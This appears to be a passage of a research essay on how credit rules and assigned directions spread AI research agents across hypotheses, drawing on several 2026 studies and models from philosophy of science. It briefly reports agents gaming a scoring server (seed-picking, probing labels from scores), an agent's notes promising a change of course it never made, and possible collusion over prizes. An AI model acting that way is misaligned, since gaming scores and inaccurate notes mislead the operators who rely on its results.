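Each agent had its own sandbox, a separate computing environment where it could run experiments. It could send predictions to a server for scoring, post findings to a shared forum and download the other agents' code. Each agent's prompt also gave it a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, or giving some training examples more weight than others. Beyond that, the agents decided what to do.

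No agent earned a reward for differing from the others. The server measured only the gap recovered, so an agent that copied a successful method would have scored as well as the agent that invented it. Only a small difference in their prompts led the agents toward different hypotheses.

A second team of nine agents, which had no assigned directions, improved more slowly and finished with a much lower score than the directed team. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69. Their improvement over the human baseline was therefore more than half as large as the directed team's.

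Wen and colleagues also measured how varied the ideas were. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (where a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, ensembles and changes to the loss function. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of active agents working in each family

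If all nine agents work in the same family, the entropy is 0. If six work on self-training and three on ensembles, it is 0.92 bits. If each works in a different family, it is 3.17 bits, the maximum for a team of nine.

Without assigned directions, the entropy fell quickly as agents converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training. It did not collapse when agents had assigned directions, even though they could read everything on the forum. The team thus maintained variety without the limits on communication that preserved it in Zollman's models.

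### How far the result extends

The experiment had one team in each condition. Nine agents that share a forum are not nine separate trials, because one lucky discovery can help them all. Wen and colleagues calculated margins of error for the entropy by resampling agents within each team, so the margins do not show how much a second pair of teams might have differed.

The directions may have helped by giving agents hints as well as by adding variety. A suggestion to reweight the training data is a hint from an experienced researcher, and the undirected agents did not get one. Testing a team whose members all saw the full list of directions and chose freely would help separate the effect of the hints from that of spreading out.

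The task also suited this approach unusually well, because a server could score any idea automatically. Agents could submit as many times as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time to work out the correct labels from the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, and it warns that most alignment problems lack such a clear measure of success. Without one, an agent would take much longer to learn whether its assigned direction was any good.

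The methods also did not always work on other tasks and models. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain of half a point was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely, and they tested only one method on it.

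### Vague directions and detailed ideas

Assigned directions seem to work best when they leave the agent room to develop its own ideas. During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance and gave those to the agents, which then did much worse. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded good also failed when tested, and agents committed to them wasted compute they could have moved elsewhere after the first bad results.

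A fixed workflow made agents do worse for a similar reason. Agents that had to propose an idea, write a plan, write the code and then run a full experiment rushed into large runs without testing their assumptions. Agents without a fixed workflow first designed small experiments to check whether an idea's main assumption was true.

The team also considered evolutionary search, in which a program keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores. The program can preserve variety by giving extra weight to neglected directions, which resembles a dissent reward. But because it uses only the final score, it may drop a whole direction when a promising idea fails because of a badly chosen setting. An agent that reads the training logs can fix the setting and try again.

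Sharing worked best when every finding was copied into each agent's sandbox, where the agent could browse them all. Searching a remote database worked less well, because agents found only what they already knew to look for. These lessons all support loose assignments and easy access to other agents' results, but they come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale.

### Independent runs and the choice of an answer

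A simpler option is to let the agents work independently and pick the best result at the end. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, tested this on symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data. Agents saw the names and meanings of the variables and five rows of data, and proposed a formula on each call. Every condition used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 calls for each of 100 problems.

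The score was minus the base-10 logarithm of the prediction error on new data, scaled so that always guessing the average scores about 0. An increase of 1 means the error is ten times smaller. The researchers divided the 50 calls among different numbers of agents, each of which saw only its own earlier answers. A fixed rule then chose the formula that best fitted the training data.

| Agents and calls | Mean score | Problems where the formula beat guessing the average | Typical number of distinct formulas |
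|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 50 calls | −0.53 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 agents, 25 calls each | −0.30 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 agents, 10 calls each | −0.10 | 19 | 8.5 |
| 10 agents, 5 calls each | 0.17 | 38 | 15.5 |

Ten agents beat one on 86 of 100 problems and lost on 11. The mean improvement was 0.70, or an error about five times smaller. The median improvement was only 0.11, or an error about 22% smaller, so a few large successes account for much of the mean. The ten agents still performed poorly, doing no better than guessing the average on 62 problems.

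Much of the variety comes from agents starting afresh. A single agent given 50 calls usually repeated itself, and so did each member of an independent team. In about four-fifths of cases, one form of the formula made up at least 80% of an agent's proposals. Different agents repeated different formulas, though, so the team had more to choose from. The experiment cannot show whether the gain came from the number of agents, their shorter histories or both, because these changed together.

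Shi and colleagues then let teams of five agents communicate in three arrangements. In a ring, each agent read the latest answer from the agent before it. In the second arrangement, a central agent exchanged answers with the other four. With full communication, every agent saw all the others' answers from the previous round. The ring scored 0.33 lower than five isolated agents (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.49 lower). The central-agent arrangement scored 0.03 higher and full communication 0.10 higher, but these differences were too uncertain to show whether either helped or hurt.

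Rings did well in Zollman's simulations, but those agents exchanged experimental results and kept their own beliefs. In this experiment, the agents passed along formulas and reasons without any measure of fit, so a good formula looked no better than a bad one. The agents in the ring also worked in sequence, so a single suggestion could pass from one to the next. The ring typically produced 2 distinct formulas, the same as one agent alone. An operator who limits communication should therefore consider what agents pass on, as well as how many others they can hear from.

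The comparison also depended on how the system chose its final answer. When it chose from every formula the team had proposed, full communication scored 0.10 higher than isolation. When it chose from the last round alone, full communication scored 0.75 lower, and only this second difference had a confidence interval that excluded zero. The formulas were the same in both comparisons. The communicating teams lost more than the isolated teams when the system ignored earlier rounds, which suggests that they had found good formulas and then dropped them. Keeping a record of every proposal takes almost no resources and would have prevented most of that loss.

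Shi and colleagues found no consistent evidence that independent teams did better because they produced more distinct formulas. For each problem, they compared the change in the number of distinct formulas with the change in score when agents communicated. The correlation between the two changes was −0.02 for the ring, 0.26 for the central agent and 0.08 for full communication. A further analysis that allowed for two opposite effects gave no clearer result. An operator therefore should not treat the number of different ideas as a measure of success, and should be even more careful about rewarding it.

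The researchers repeated part of the work with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, on 41 problems. Five independent agents again beat one agent, by 1.04 on average, and the ring again did worse than isolation, by 1.18. Nearly half of the problems in each comparison were ties. The researchers ran each condition only once per problem, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### What isolation costs

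Agents that never communicate can't combine their discoveries. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that improve the training of a small language model and share their results. Performance is measured in the bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The full system lowered this number from 0.998 to 0.9777 in 71 experiments. Six agents with no contact lowered it to 0.9833 in 50 experiments, about 72% of the full system's improvement. The isolated agents that made progress followed separate paths, and their best programs were incompatible.

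The smaller number of experiments may explain part of that difference, and the isolated version also had fewer agents. But the difference is consistent with Derex and Boyd's experiment, where groups did better by exploring separately and then combining what they had found. If the agents' solutions have become incompatible by the time they share them, the operator can use only one of the results it paid for.

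One way to reduce this drawback is to let agents share everything but give them different jobs. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three teams of four agents that wrote fast code for graphics processors. The agents worked independently in the first team, shared their experience in the second, and both shared their experience and had specialised research roles in the third. Sharing alone made the code faster in five of seven comparable cases. Sharing with roles produced the fastest code in all seven, taking 1.9% to 27.5% less time than the independent team's code. The researchers did not measure whether the roles led agents to explore different directions, so the roles may have helped in some other way.

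Another compromise is to have agents write down their ideas before they see anyone else's. Groups of people have used this method, the nominal group technique, for decades. Chen, Tong and colleagues (*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026) tried it with groups of agents that discussed a topic and then wrote a joint research proposal. They ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics and used the Vendi score to measure how varied each topic's 50 proposals were. They conclude that independent writing preserves variety, and their discussions did start out more varied when agents wrote first.

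However, in the same paper's most controlled test, writing independently before discussion did not make the finished proposals more varied than ordinary discussion, in which agents saw everything from the start. When the prompts described the agents as senior researchers, independent writing lowered the average from 3.13 to 2.67 distinct ideas per topic, with a drop on all 20 topics. When the prompts described them as first-year doctoral students, the average hardly changed (2.24 and 2.20). Early variety within a discussion evidently does not guarantee variety in what the discussions produce. If the operator wants several different proposals, it is probably safer to save the first drafts than to rely on the discussion to preserve them.

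Chen and colleagues also split agents into small groups that changed at random every round. Agents in these groups kept criticising one another's ideas later into the discussion than agents in ordinary groups did, based on a language model's ratings of how much each message disagreed with or departed from the previous one. With a reasoning model, o1-mini, the same arrangement seemed to reduce variety, though the agents' descriptions also changed in that comparison. Sparse communication therefore has no reliable effect across models, so an operator has to test it on the agents in use.

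The structure of authority may matter as much as the number of links between agents. In some discussions, a leader assigned each of the other agents something to cover. In about 61% of these sessions, agents opened their replies by building on or praising earlier comments, and in fewer than 1% they opened with a challenge. The final proposals mostly recombined the leader's first suggestions. In leaderless groups of agents playing doctoral students, the agents raised their own questions, and their proposals were the most varied of the five kinds of group with all topics pooled.

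Another language model rated the student groups' more varied proposals slightly lower overall, at 7.88 out of 10 against 8.50 for groups of experts from different fields, whose proposals were the least varied. But it rated the students' proposals much higher for feasibility, at 7.95 against 6.42. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the experiment cannot show which groups had the better ideas.

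### Holding agents to a direction

Agents that start in different places may still abandon a difficult hypothesis as soon as an easier one appears. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried to prevent this in Station, a simulated research community. Six agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own research directions, ran experiments, and published papers that the others could read.

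Time in Station passes in steps called ticks, and each agent acts once per tick. A new agent works without contact with the others for its first 20 ticks. It also has to submit a research proposal to a supervisor, another agent that cannot run experiments. The proposal commits the agent to its chosen direction for a set number of ticks, and the supervisor lets it break this commitment only in exceptional cases, such as when essential software is missing. Every 50 ticks, the agent has to stop and consider whether its work is important and whether it should continue.

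Du and Chung gave agents the main questions from three recent machine-learning papers but hid the findings. They divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered. Station rediscovered 62.7% on average, compared with 15.4% for a system in which a central agent delegates tasks, and 14.4% to 20.6% for versions of AI Scientist-v2, which searches through a tree of experiments. All the systems had the same total experiment time.

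This is good evidence that agents can investigate a question well without anyone assigning their directions, but it does not show which part of Station is responsible. On one of the three questions, removing both the supervisor and the periodic reflection lowered the recovery rate from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the centrally controlled system's 6.1%. The remaining advantage could come from the mixture of models, the early isolation, the shared papers or something else.

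The supervisor seems to have made agents more persistent. The average project lasted 67.0 ticks, compared with 55.5 in the reduced version. The largest loss in the reduced version was in findings that required agents to build on their own earlier work. Agents without a supervisor more often kept making similar measurements without connecting them to the main question.

Persistence wastes effort when the direction is poor. Du and Chung asked an author of one of the original papers to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with that paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they focused on minor details. A commitment rule would keep agents from abandoning trivial hypotheses early, as well as good minority ones.

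An operator also has to make sure that agents can't exempt themselves from the rule. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents had to explore for 48 hours before they could start writing a paper. Another agent could waive this requirement if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. An agent built to finish the project, or a helper that reasons in the same way, is a poor judge of whether the search has gone on long enough.

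### Reserving attempts for untried ideas

An operator can set aside a share of attempts for ideas that nobody has tried, instead of keeping whole agents on different directions. The main case for this comes from a research programme with only one agent. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an agent design an image-recognition network over about ten weeks, using roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent changed one thing at a time in its current best design, keeping the change if accuracy improved and undoing it otherwise.

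The first successful change provided about 80% of the total improvement on the first set of images. After thirteen attempts, progress almost stopped. Only six of the agent's next 29 attempts succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. People then gave it access to scientific literature and told it that it could change the network's code as well as its settings. The share of attempts that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the agent made modest progress again.

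The keep-or-discard rule can trap an agent at a local optimum, because it rejects any change that doesn't help on its own. Safdar and Saadeldin think this rule explains most of the agent's caution. But the agent also avoided bold ideas for several attempts after one failed, even when the instructions allowed them.

They suggest requiring the agent to try a completely new mechanism at regular intervals, however likely it thinks the mechanism is to work. They also suggest letting it develop several designs at once or return to one it had abandoned. They did not test any of these changes, and the evidence comes from a single run.

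Their figures do allow a rough estimate of the gains lost by reserving attempts for new ideas. The 29 slow attempts gained about 1 percentage point in total, or 0.035 points each. Reserving a fifth of them, about six attempts, would have given up around 0.2 points. The reserve would have produced a net gain if just one of the six new ideas had gained more than that. The first six attempts gained about 3.8 points each on average, so the same reserve would have given up far more at the start. An operator could begin with a small reserve and increase it when ordinary attempts stop producing much improvement.

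In the last phase of the programme, people required the agent to propose bold structural changes and gave it five examples. It tried versions of all five, but only two of its eighteen attempts succeeded, for a total gain of 0.26 points. This phase used a much harder set of images, so the low success rate may have had little to do with the boldness of the ideas. Even so, an operator should expect most attempts reserved for new ideas to fail.

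### Asking agents to question their assumptions

The easiest option is to ask agents to think more broadly, but a general request seems to do little. Chen and colleagues compared prompts that told agents what to focus on with prompts that invited them to explore freely and follow their interests. The variety of the proposals did not differ by a statistically significant amount, whether the agents were playing senior or junior researchers.

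A list of alternatives may not be enough either. The original instructions for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent listed several directions, including training the network on progressively harder examples and learning from a larger network. The agent read them but kept making small changes close to its last success. Late in the programme, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the same design. An operator who read only the notes would have expected the agent to change course, so the operator has to check what the next experiment tests.

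More specific questions at set times may help. Station periodically prompts agents to judge their work as a human researcher in the field would. One agent was studying how a game-playing system kept track of walls that never moved, which had little to do with the main question of how the system planned. After reflecting, the agent applied the same method to the boxes that the system had to push, which were relevant to planning. But such questions do not necessarily create variety. After 71.7% of the 92 reflections that Du and Chung examined, agents went further in the direction they were already pursuing or checked its results.

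When agents share an assumption, the operator probably needs to name it and assign someone to test it. Suppose every agent blames a failed training run on the data. An instruction to "consider other explanations" would leave the choice of explanation to agents that already agree. The operator could instead tell one agent to repeat the run with the same data and a lower learning rate, which would produce evidence whatever that agent believes.

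### When assignment fails

Not every research task needs more variety. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Agents that settled on an approach early and explored in a focused way tended to do better, while more varied solutions were not associated with better results. This is only a correlation, since agents may settle early because they have found something good. Still, it is a reason for caution about spreading agents out on a task where the first reasonable approach can be steadily improved.

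Where variety is useful, the designer has to know which directions are worth assigning, but not which one will succeed. Wen and colleagues report that their agents did well in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. But the right direction has to be on the designer's list, or close enough to something on it for an agent to find.

Suppose nine agents choose their own directions, and each has a 5% chance of choosing the one that turns out to be right. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one agent chooses it is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. If they all make the same choice, the chance is only 5%. Now suppose the designer assigns each agent a different direction, and there is a 30% chance that the right one is among the nine. Assignment raises the chance from 5% to 30% for agents that would all choose alike, but lowers it from 37% to 30% for independent agents.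 Because copies of one model, and to a lesser extent different models, tend to have similar ideas, even an imperfect list will often help.

A list of hypotheses can leave out the right one. A research director who drew up a list for peptic ulcers from the literature of the early 1950s would probably have assigned people to acid, stress and surgery. Their work would have looked varied, but nobody would have been studying bacteria. Asking a language model to write the list carries the same risk. The ideas that Claude wrote for Wen and colleagues were skewed towards the directions that undirected agents already preferred.

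An operator can limit this risk by leaving some agents without an assignment and letting the others change direction after a fair test. Adding directions to the list as results come in also helps, but somebody has to read and judge the results. One person can do that for nine agents, but when thousands of agents work on questions that change every day, the agents have to propose the directions themselves, and the operator then needs a rule that gives them a reason to pursue neglected hypotheses.

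## Credit rules that spread agents over hypotheses

When agents choose their own work, the operator has to decide what to reward. Suppose two agents can each test one of two hypotheses. Exactly one hypothesis is right, the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Testing the right hypothesis earns a prize of 1, split equally if both agents test it. If one agent is already testing the first hypothesis, the other can expect 0.7 / 2 = 0.35 from joining it, or 0.30 from testing the second. It therefore joins, nobody tests the second hypothesis, and coverage, the probability that the right hypothesis gets tested, is 0.7.

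If the operator pays only an agent that makes the discovery alone, testing the same hypothesis as the colleague earns nothing, while testing the other still earns 0.30 on average. The agents therefore test different hypotheses, and coverage rises to 1. Both still think the favourite is more likely to be right, and neither has to claim otherwise.

When two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, splitting the prize equally is enough to separate two agents, because a half share of the favourite is worth 0.30 and the other hypothesis is worth 0.40. This works whenever the favourite's probability is below two-thirds. With eight agents, at least one leaves the favourite whenever its probability is below eight-ninths. An operator with many agents and few hypotheses may therefore need no stronger rule than a shared prize.

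Both rules reward only success, so an agent that picks an absurd hypothesis just to be different can expect almost no reward. A bonus for stated disagreement would reward that agent even if its hypothesis failed.

### Kitcher's prize-seekers

Philosophers of science studied this kind of incentive long before anyone ran research agents. Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. In one country, the chemists are high-minded and all choose crystallography, and they never find the structure. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Some of them switch to model-building because they would compete with fewer chemists using that method.

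A numerical example shows how well selfishness can work. Suppose ten chemists choose between a method with at most a 60% chance of success and one with at most a 30% chance. When *n* people work on a method, its chance of success is its maximum multiplied by 1 − e^(−*n*/2). Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

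| People on the better and worse method | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 60% |
| 7 and 3 | 81% |
| 6 and 4 | 83% |

The best division is six people on the better method and four on the worse. If everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, the prize-seekers settle at seven and three. There, each person on the better method has an 8.3% chance of winning and would have 6.5% after switching. Each person on the worse method has 7.8% and would have 7.4% after switching. Nobody gains by switching, so this division is a Nash equilibrium.

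Prize-seekers can still all stay with one method if the alternative needs many people before it has much chance of working. Suppose forty chemists are all using the better method, and each method now needs ten people to reach its maximum chance of success. By Kitcher's formula, a chemist who switched alone would have a 0.8% chance of the prize, compared with 1.5% for staying. If four switched together, each would have a 2.6% chance. Kitcher's remedy is to let laboratory directors move whole teams. The equivalent for research agents would be to award compute in blocks large enough for a fair test, since rewarding one agent's small experiment might never get a neglected approach started.

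Kitcher also considers a choice between two theories, where dividing the community has a price, since some people are bound to work on the false one. In a simplified version, division is better when

*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems once enough people work on it. *u*₂ is the value of settling the dispute through divided work, and *u*₁ is the larger value of having everyone work on the true theory from the start. With *p* = 0.6, *u*₂ = 0.5 and *u*₁ = 1, the left side is 0.3. The community should divide if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but not if they are 0.7 and 0.3. Covering every hypothesis is therefore not always worthwhile when work on the wrong one takes a lot of resources.

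### Priority and equal shares

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, a custom known as the priority rule. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains the rule as a way to distribute researchers among projects. He argues that it suits science because discovering the same thing a second time usually adds little benefit.

Among equally fast agents, the priority rule gives the same expected payoff as an equal split. If two agents test the right hypothesis and each is equally likely to finish first, each has a half chance of the whole prize, which is worth 0.5 on average. With *n* equal agents, each expects 1/*n* under either rule. The priority rule therefore leaves both agents on the 0.7 favourite, just as splitting does. But it makes each reward less predictable, so a training method would need more runs to learn from it.

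This changes when agents work at different speeds. If one agent wins 80% of races, the slower one expects only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from working on the favourite and does better with the other hypothesis. A race can therefore push weaker agents towards neglected hypotheses, which may be a poor allocation if those are also harder to test.

Races between human researchers are also less harsh than the rule implies. Stein (2021), in research with Ryan Hill, examined races in structural biology, where a public database shows which teams were working on the same problem. Teams that lost were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20% fewer citations. If citations were the only credit and the winner lost none by being in a race, an agent in a two-way race could expect 0.9 of a prize. Joining a colleague on a 0.6 favourite would then be worth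 0.54, against 0.40 for the alternative. Such credit spreads researchers less than an equal split does.

### What agents must know about one another

Kitcher and Strevens assume all scientists know how many people work on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped each assumption in turn. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project of equal value. They rewarded each scientist for how much that scientist added to the project's chance of success, another scheme Strevens had analysed.

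With full information, most of the scientists chose the harder project, which was the right choice because the easier one needed fewer people. The researchers then placed the scientists at random on a map and limited how far each could see. A scientist with a range of about 24 units could see everyone. At 12 units or less, a majority chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who saw only a few colleagues on the easier project overestimated how much one more person would add to it.

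Differing opinions about how easy the projects were did less damage. They led between 1% and 12% of the 500 scientists to work on the wrong project, usually the easier one. In a group of 50, even small differences of opinion led about 17% to work on the wrong project, this time the harder one.

Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse, because it already favours the project most likely to succeed. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later considered several ways one research programme can attract far more people than it should.

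An operator can fix the first of these problems more easily than a scientific community can. A public register of which agents are testing which hypotheses, updated whenever an agent starts or stops, would show every agent how many others are working on each hypothesis. Agents would still disagree about each hypothesis's prospects, and an operator could reduce that disagreement only by sharing evidence.

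### Sixteen boxes and eight searchers

In the two-hypothesis example, the agents already know the probabilities. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) adds a step in which they gather evidence first. A prize is equally likely to be in any one of sixteen boxes, and each of eight searchers receives a private clue naming a box. A clue names the right box 20% of the time and each wrong box about 5.3% of the time. It is weak evidence, but much better than a random guess, which would be right 6.25% of the time. Each searcher then opens one box, and the group succeeds if anyone finds the prize.

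If the searchers all follow their own clues, the group fails only when every clue is wrong. Each clue is wrong with probability 0.8, and the clues are independent, so all eight are wrong with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.168. The group therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.832.

Suppose they pool their clues and all open the box that most clues name, breaking ties at random. The pooled answer is right 38% of the time, nearly twice as often as a single clue. But eight searchers at one box find no more than one would, so the group's chance of success falls from 83% to 38%.

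| What the searchers do | Chance that the group succeeds | Average number of boxes opened | Average chance that a searcher's box is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the pooled answer | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Pool the clues, then compete for a split prize | 0.60 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| Follow their own clues | 0.83 | 6.2 | 0.20 |
| Pool the clues, then follow a plan that sends one searcher to each of the eight likeliest boxes | 0.86 | 8.0 | 0.11 |

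The last two columns explain the result. As the group opens more boxes, each searcher's own box becomes less likely to be right, but the group becomes more likely to succeed. An operator who scored each agent by how often its own hypothesis was right would rank the four arrangements in reverse order of the group's chance of success.

Even a little conformity lowers the success rate here. If one of eight searchers switches to the pooled answer while the other seven follow their own clues, success falls from 83.2% to 79.1%. At least one clue always points to the pooled answer, so the switch adds no new box to the search and may abandon the only correct clue.

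The plan does better than private clues by redirecting searchers whose clues coincide. On average, eight clues point to about six different boxes, so the planner sends one searcher to each of these and the rest to boxes that no clue pointed to. The gain is less than three percentage points, and seven searchers with a plan do about as well as eight following their own clues. If the agents' evidence is independent, letting them act on it without a plan provides nearly all the benefit.

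### Why splitting the prize falls short

In the split-prize version, the searchers see all the clues but cannot agree on who goes where. Nakajima assumes that they all choose at random with the same probabilities. If a box has probability *π* of holding the prize and each of *N* searchers opens it with probability *s*, a searcher that opens it expects

*π* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*) / (*N* × *s*)

The first factor attracts searchers to a box, and the second falls as more of them choose it. In equilibrium, every opened box offers the same expected payment, and nobody opens a box that would offer less even to a lone searcher.

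This competition raises success from 38% to 60%, but the searchers still crowd the boxes with the most clues. In a much larger version of the model, with the same ratio of searchers to boxes, they ignore every box that only one clue points to. Searchers in that version succeed 85% of the time with private clues and 55% with the split prize. Almost all of the difference comes from cases where exactly one clue points to the right box. In research, an equal split of credit can lead agents to neglect a correct hypothesis that has only one piece of evidence behind it, as new minority hypotheses often do.

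Equal splitting does guarantee that the best planned coverage is at most 2 − 1/*N* times the coverage in any equilibrium, where *N* is the number of agents. For two agents the limit is 1.5, so they get at least two-thirds of the best possible coverage. For eight agents it is 1.875, which guarantees about 53%. This holds because an agent can always leave for a neglected hypothesis. If no agent wants to, the neglected hypotheses cannot be worth much more than what the agents already earn.

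In the worst case, one hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and eight others have 1/16 each. If all eight agents choose the first, each expects a credit of 1/16 and would expect the same after moving to any other. They may all stay, with coverage of 0.5, when a planner could have reached 0.94.

The guarantee also covers agents that learn by trial and error, as long as each earns about as much in the long run as it would have by sticking to its best single choice. This matters because trained agents are unlikely to calculate an equilibrium.

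An operator can also keep the split and raise the prize for the neglected hypothesis. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, a prize of 1.2 for discovering that the second hypothesis is right makes it worth 0.36, slightly more than a half share of the favourite. Kleinberg and Oren studied such rewards as a model of research grants. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), their main finding is that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved. Collet and Korman (2018) point out in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* that setting such prizes correctly requires knowing how many agents will compete. A rule that depends only on how many agents found the answer does not require this knowledge.

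### Paying only for unique discoveries

Nakajima calls the alternative the sole-rescue rule. If exactly one searcher opens the right box, it receives the whole prize, and if several do, nobody receives anything. A searcher that shares a box therefore does better by moving to an unoccupied one. Once every searcher has its own box, each prefers the most likely box that no other searcher has taken. If each searcher makes a definite choice and none can gain by changing it, they must occupy the eight most likely boxes, which is the planner's assignment. The rule works because it rewards an agent for what it adds to coverage, whereas an equal split rewards an agent for being right even if the group would have found the answer without it.

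However, this result assumes that agents do not choose at random. They may do so if they choose at the same time and cannot tell which of them should take which hypothesis. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, each agent would then test the favourite with probability 0.7, because this makes the expected credit the same for both hypotheses (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). The probability that at least one agent tests the favourite is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and for the other hypothesis it is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Coverage is therefore 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79, well short of 1.

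| Probabilities | Reward | Coverage if agents see each other's choices | Coverage if they choose blindly by the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | Split the prize | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | Pay only a sole discoverer | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Split the prize | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Pay only a sole discoverer | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Collet and Korman prove that paying an agent only if it alone finds the answer gives the best coverage that identical agents can reach without coordinating. Any other rule based on the number of agents that find the answer, including a harsher one, does worse for some set of probabilities. For example, if two agents that made the same discovery each had to pay a fine of half a prize, they would choose the hypothesis with probability 0.7 too rarely, and coverage would fall from 0.79 to 0.77. An operator should therefore withhold payment for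 duplicated discoveries but not fine agents for them.

In this example, letting agents see each other's choices would improve coverage more than changing the reward for agents that choose blindly would. If agents chose one at a time, each checking a register of earlier choices, coverage would rise from 79% to 100%. With eight equally likely hypotheses and eight agents choosing at random, coverage is only 1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66% under either reward, and taking turns this way would also raise it to 100%.

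Another weakness is that agents can collude. If two agents find the answer and both report it, neither earns anything. They gain if only one reports it and shares the prize with the other, but the operator then loses a confirming result.

The sole-discoverer rule discourages replication even when agents are honest. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being right, and a test gives the correct verdict 90% of the time whether the hypothesis is right or wrong. One positive result raises its probability to 79%, and a second independent one raises it to 97%. The second test is useful, but under this rule it earns nothing and cancels the first agent's payment. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) argues that even the milder priority rule systematically discourages replication, and that the case made by Kitcher and Strevens assumes that findings can be trusted to replicate. An operator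 who pays for unique discoveries should therefore commission replications separately and exclude them when counting how many agents made a discovery.

### Rewarding difference without evidence

In the sixteen-box model, an informed group does worse when an operator tries to get variety more easily by telling a few agents to ignore the evidence and try something else. Nakajima replaced some of the searchers that follow their own clues with uninformed explorers, and the group did best with no explorers. Each searcher that follows its clue has a 20% chance of finding the right box, while an explorer choosing at random has a one in sixteen chance. With one explorer, the group's chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁷ × 15/16 = 80.3%, compared with 83.2% when all eight follow their clues.

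A group that has already settled on one answer does better if one member explores at random, and better still if that member follows the evidence. If seven searchers open the pooled answer and the eighth opens one of the other boxes at random, success rises from 38.3% to 42.5%. If the eighth opens the second most likely box instead, success rises to 52.8%.

The sole-discoverer rule is clearly a better way to reward dissent than a flat bonus for working on something different. Under the sole-discoverer rule, the expected reward for an agent alone on a hypothesis equals the probability that the hypothesis is right, so the second most likely box is worth several times as much as a random one. A flat bonus would give the same reward for both.

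Agents can still reasonably work on hypotheses without direct support. The planner sends some searchers to boxes that no clue points to, but only after it has covered every box with a clue. An agent loses nothing by trying an unsupported hypothesis if it would otherwise repeat a colleague's work, but it does lose something if it has to abandon its own evidence to do so.

### Agents that copy a common source

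So far, the searchers' clues have been independent, which is rarely true of language models. Nakajima therefore adds a common source that is as accurate as an ordinary clue. Each searcher copies this source with probability *c* and otherwise receives its own clue. Both the planner and the searchers competing for a split prize know about the copying and allow for it.

| Chance that a searcher copies the common source | All follow the pooled answer | Split the prize | Follow own clues | Planned assignment |
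|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

As copying increases, every arrangement gets worse, but following private clues suffers most because more searchers have the same clue. When *c* passes about 0.79, the split prize does better than private clues. The planner's advantage over private clues grows from under 3 percentage points to 34. If every searcher copies the source, all the clues point to one box, which is right 20% of the time. The planner still opens seven more, each with a 5.3% chance, and succeeds 57% of the time.

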